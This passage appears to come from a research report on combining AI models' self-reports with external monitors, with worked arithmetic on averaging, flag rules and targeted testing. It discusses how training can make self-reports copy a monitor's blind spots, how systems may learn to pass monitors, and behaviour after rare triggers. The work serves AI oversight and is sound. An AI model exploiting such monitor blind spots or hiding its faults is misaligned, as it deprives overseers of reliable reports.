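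In step 4, the developer should check whether adding the self-report to the monitor's prediction improves forecasts on new situations. Subtracting the self-report from the monitor's prediction and testing whether the gap correlates with behaviour can mislead. In the earlier example, with accuracies of 0.50 and 0.25 and a correlation of 0.5 between the sources, the gap correlates 0.25 with behaviour even though the self-report adds nothing. The gap predicts behaviour only because it includes the monitor's prediction.

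### Which source to start with

The best informant can depend on the question. Sideridis and Alghamdi (2026), in *Whose School Is Safe?*, compared reports on school safety from children, teachers and principals in 12,955 schools. The three groups' reports barely correlated. Children's reports accounted for 95% of what the reports together explained about pupils' sense of belonging. For mathematics results, the children's share was only 44%, and the three groups contributed about equally.

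The choice of outcomes and questions may explain part of this. Sideridis and Alghamdi took the predictions and the outcomes from different children, but only children reported on belonging. The adults also answered different questions from the children, and the answers from all three groups together explained no more than 13% of the variation between schools. The study is better evidence for matching the informant to the outcome than for trusting any one group.

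The next table applies this approach to language models. "Compared" means researchers have tested the suggested first source against an alternative. The suggested uses of the other source are mostly inference.

| Tendency or question | Start with | Use the other source to | Support for the first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In which subjects it gives in to pushback | Cross-model mean | Adjust slightly, using the model's predictions on the exact questions | Compared |
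| Which of two models gives in more | Measured rates for each model | Suggest situations to test | Inference |
| How cautious it is with requests | Monitor that people have checked | Find models with a misleading self-image | Compared, in 25 models |
| Whether its code works | Software tests, then a fresh copy | List the claims to verify | Compared |
| Whether it broke an instruction | Monitor that reads its reasoning | Send admitted faults for review | Preliminary comparison |
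| Whether it has recalled a fact correctly | The model, if training can make it report the internal signal | Check the fact independently | Inference from probes |
| What it does after a rare trigger | Self-report through an adapter, or analysis of its weights | Test the reported behaviour | Partly inference |
| A preference it has had no chance to show | Self-report | Offer the choice later and compare | Inference |

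If nobody can measure the behaviour directly, Blandfort and Pawar recommend starting with a similar model whose behaviour is known, or with a generic-agent question.

### Averaging, choosing or testing

Averaging is the simplest way to combine two sources, but it works best when they are about equally accurate. If the monitor has an accuracy of 0.50, the self-report has 0.25, and their errors are unrelated, an equal average scores exactly 0.50, no better than the monitor alone. If the two sources correlate 0.4, the average drops to 0.45. When Blandfort and Pawar gave equal weight to the cross-model mean and the model's own predictions, accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.52 on demographic bias but fell from 0.78 to 0.70 on exam performance.

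Unequal weights avoid this, but the developer has to estimate them from measured behaviour. With only ten situations, the estimates may be so noisy that using the better source alone is safer. Choosing a source by trait needs less data, but it discards the other source's information. It also relies on past comparisons, which may not apply to a new model.

A third option is to use disagreement between the monitor and the self-report to decide what to test. Suppose a model misbehaves often in 100 of 1,000 situations. The monitor flags 70 of these and the self-report flags 40. Each also wrongly flags 90 of the 900 safe situations, and their errors are unrelated.

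| Flagged by | Risky situations | Safe situations |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 28 | 9 |
| Monitor only | 42 | 81 |
| Self-report only | 12 | 81 |
| Neither | 18 | 729 |

An "and" rule, which restricts the model only when both sources flag a situation, applies in 37 situations and covers only 28 of the 100 risky ones. An "or" rule, which requires only one flag, covers 82 but also restricts the model in 171 safe situations. If the developer restricts the 37 situations that both sources flag and accurately tests the 216 that only one flags, it can cover the same 82 with only 9 unnecessary restrictions. If it can't test all 216, it should start with those that only the monitor flagged, since 34% of them are risky, compared with 13% of those that only the self-report flagged.

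Testing only the disagreements would not uncover the 18 risky situations that neither source flagged. A random sample of the situations that neither flagged would show roughly how common such misses are. A sample of 50 would have about a 70% chance of including at least one of the 18. This sampling matters more if the sources share errors, because they will then disagree less often and miss more of the same situations.

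Direct tests also require many exchanges. Blandfort and Pawar used 50 for each situation when they had models act out new scenarios, and each exchange could include several turns. At that rate, testing 216 situations would take 10,800 exchanges. The tests also need to recreate whatever provokes the behaviour without making the model suspect a test. De Los Reyes and Epkins (2023), in *Introduction to the Special Issue*, argue that no single instrument can serve as a "gold standard" for young people's mental health. The same caution seems wise for AI systems, so a developer should use more than one kind of test for a tendency with serious consequences.

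### How training can remove the second source

All these methods depend on the self-report containing information that the monitor lacks. A developer could remove that information by rewarding the model whenever its self-report matches the monitor's verdict, because the model would learn to reproduce the monitor's mistakes as well as its correct judgments.

The loss could be mistaken for progress because the self-report may become more accurate on its own. In the earlier example, a self-report with an accuracy of 0.25 and errors unrelated to the monitor's brings the joint accuracy to 0.53. Suppose training raises the self-report's accuracy to 0.45 but also raises its correlation with the monitor to 0.9. Its weight is then zero, because its accuracy equals the monitor's accuracy multiplied by that correlation (0.50 × 0.9 = 0.45), and the joint accuracy falls back to 0.50. The two sources also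 disagree less often, so fewer disagreements prompt a direct test.

No study has measured this effect on the combined value of self-report and monitoring, so the argument is an inference from the arithmetic. The closest evidence is from confession training, where Barak and colleagues saw confessions about word counts improve even under a weak judge. This suggests that training won't always make a model copy its judge. The risk of copying is greater for faults the judge can't verify, since a confession that shares the judge's blind spot could earn as much reward as a correct one.

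Developers can reduce the risk by keeping some monitors out of training altogether, which means not using them to calculate rewards, select training examples or choose which version of a model to keep. Similarly, Barak and colleagues regard written reasoning as complementary to confessions, partly because training rewards only the confessions for honesty.

A held-out monitor can still lose its independence. If it is built on a model similar to the one behind the training monitor, a system that learns to pass one monitor may also pass the other. Developers could also train against the held-out monitor indirectly by revising a system repeatedly until the monitor stops flagging problems. To limit these risks, they could use the held-out monitor rarely, build it on a different model family, or give it different evidence, such as ordinary sessions instead of tests.

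They can also check for copying by comparing the self-report with both monitors and with measured behaviour, before and after training. If agreement with the training monitor rises much more than accuracy against behaviour, the model is probably learning to copy that monitor's verdicts. A monitor can also copy the model if it reads the model's confession before reaching a verdict. Recording the monitor's verdict before showing it the confession would preserve an independent reading and still let the monitor use what the model admits.
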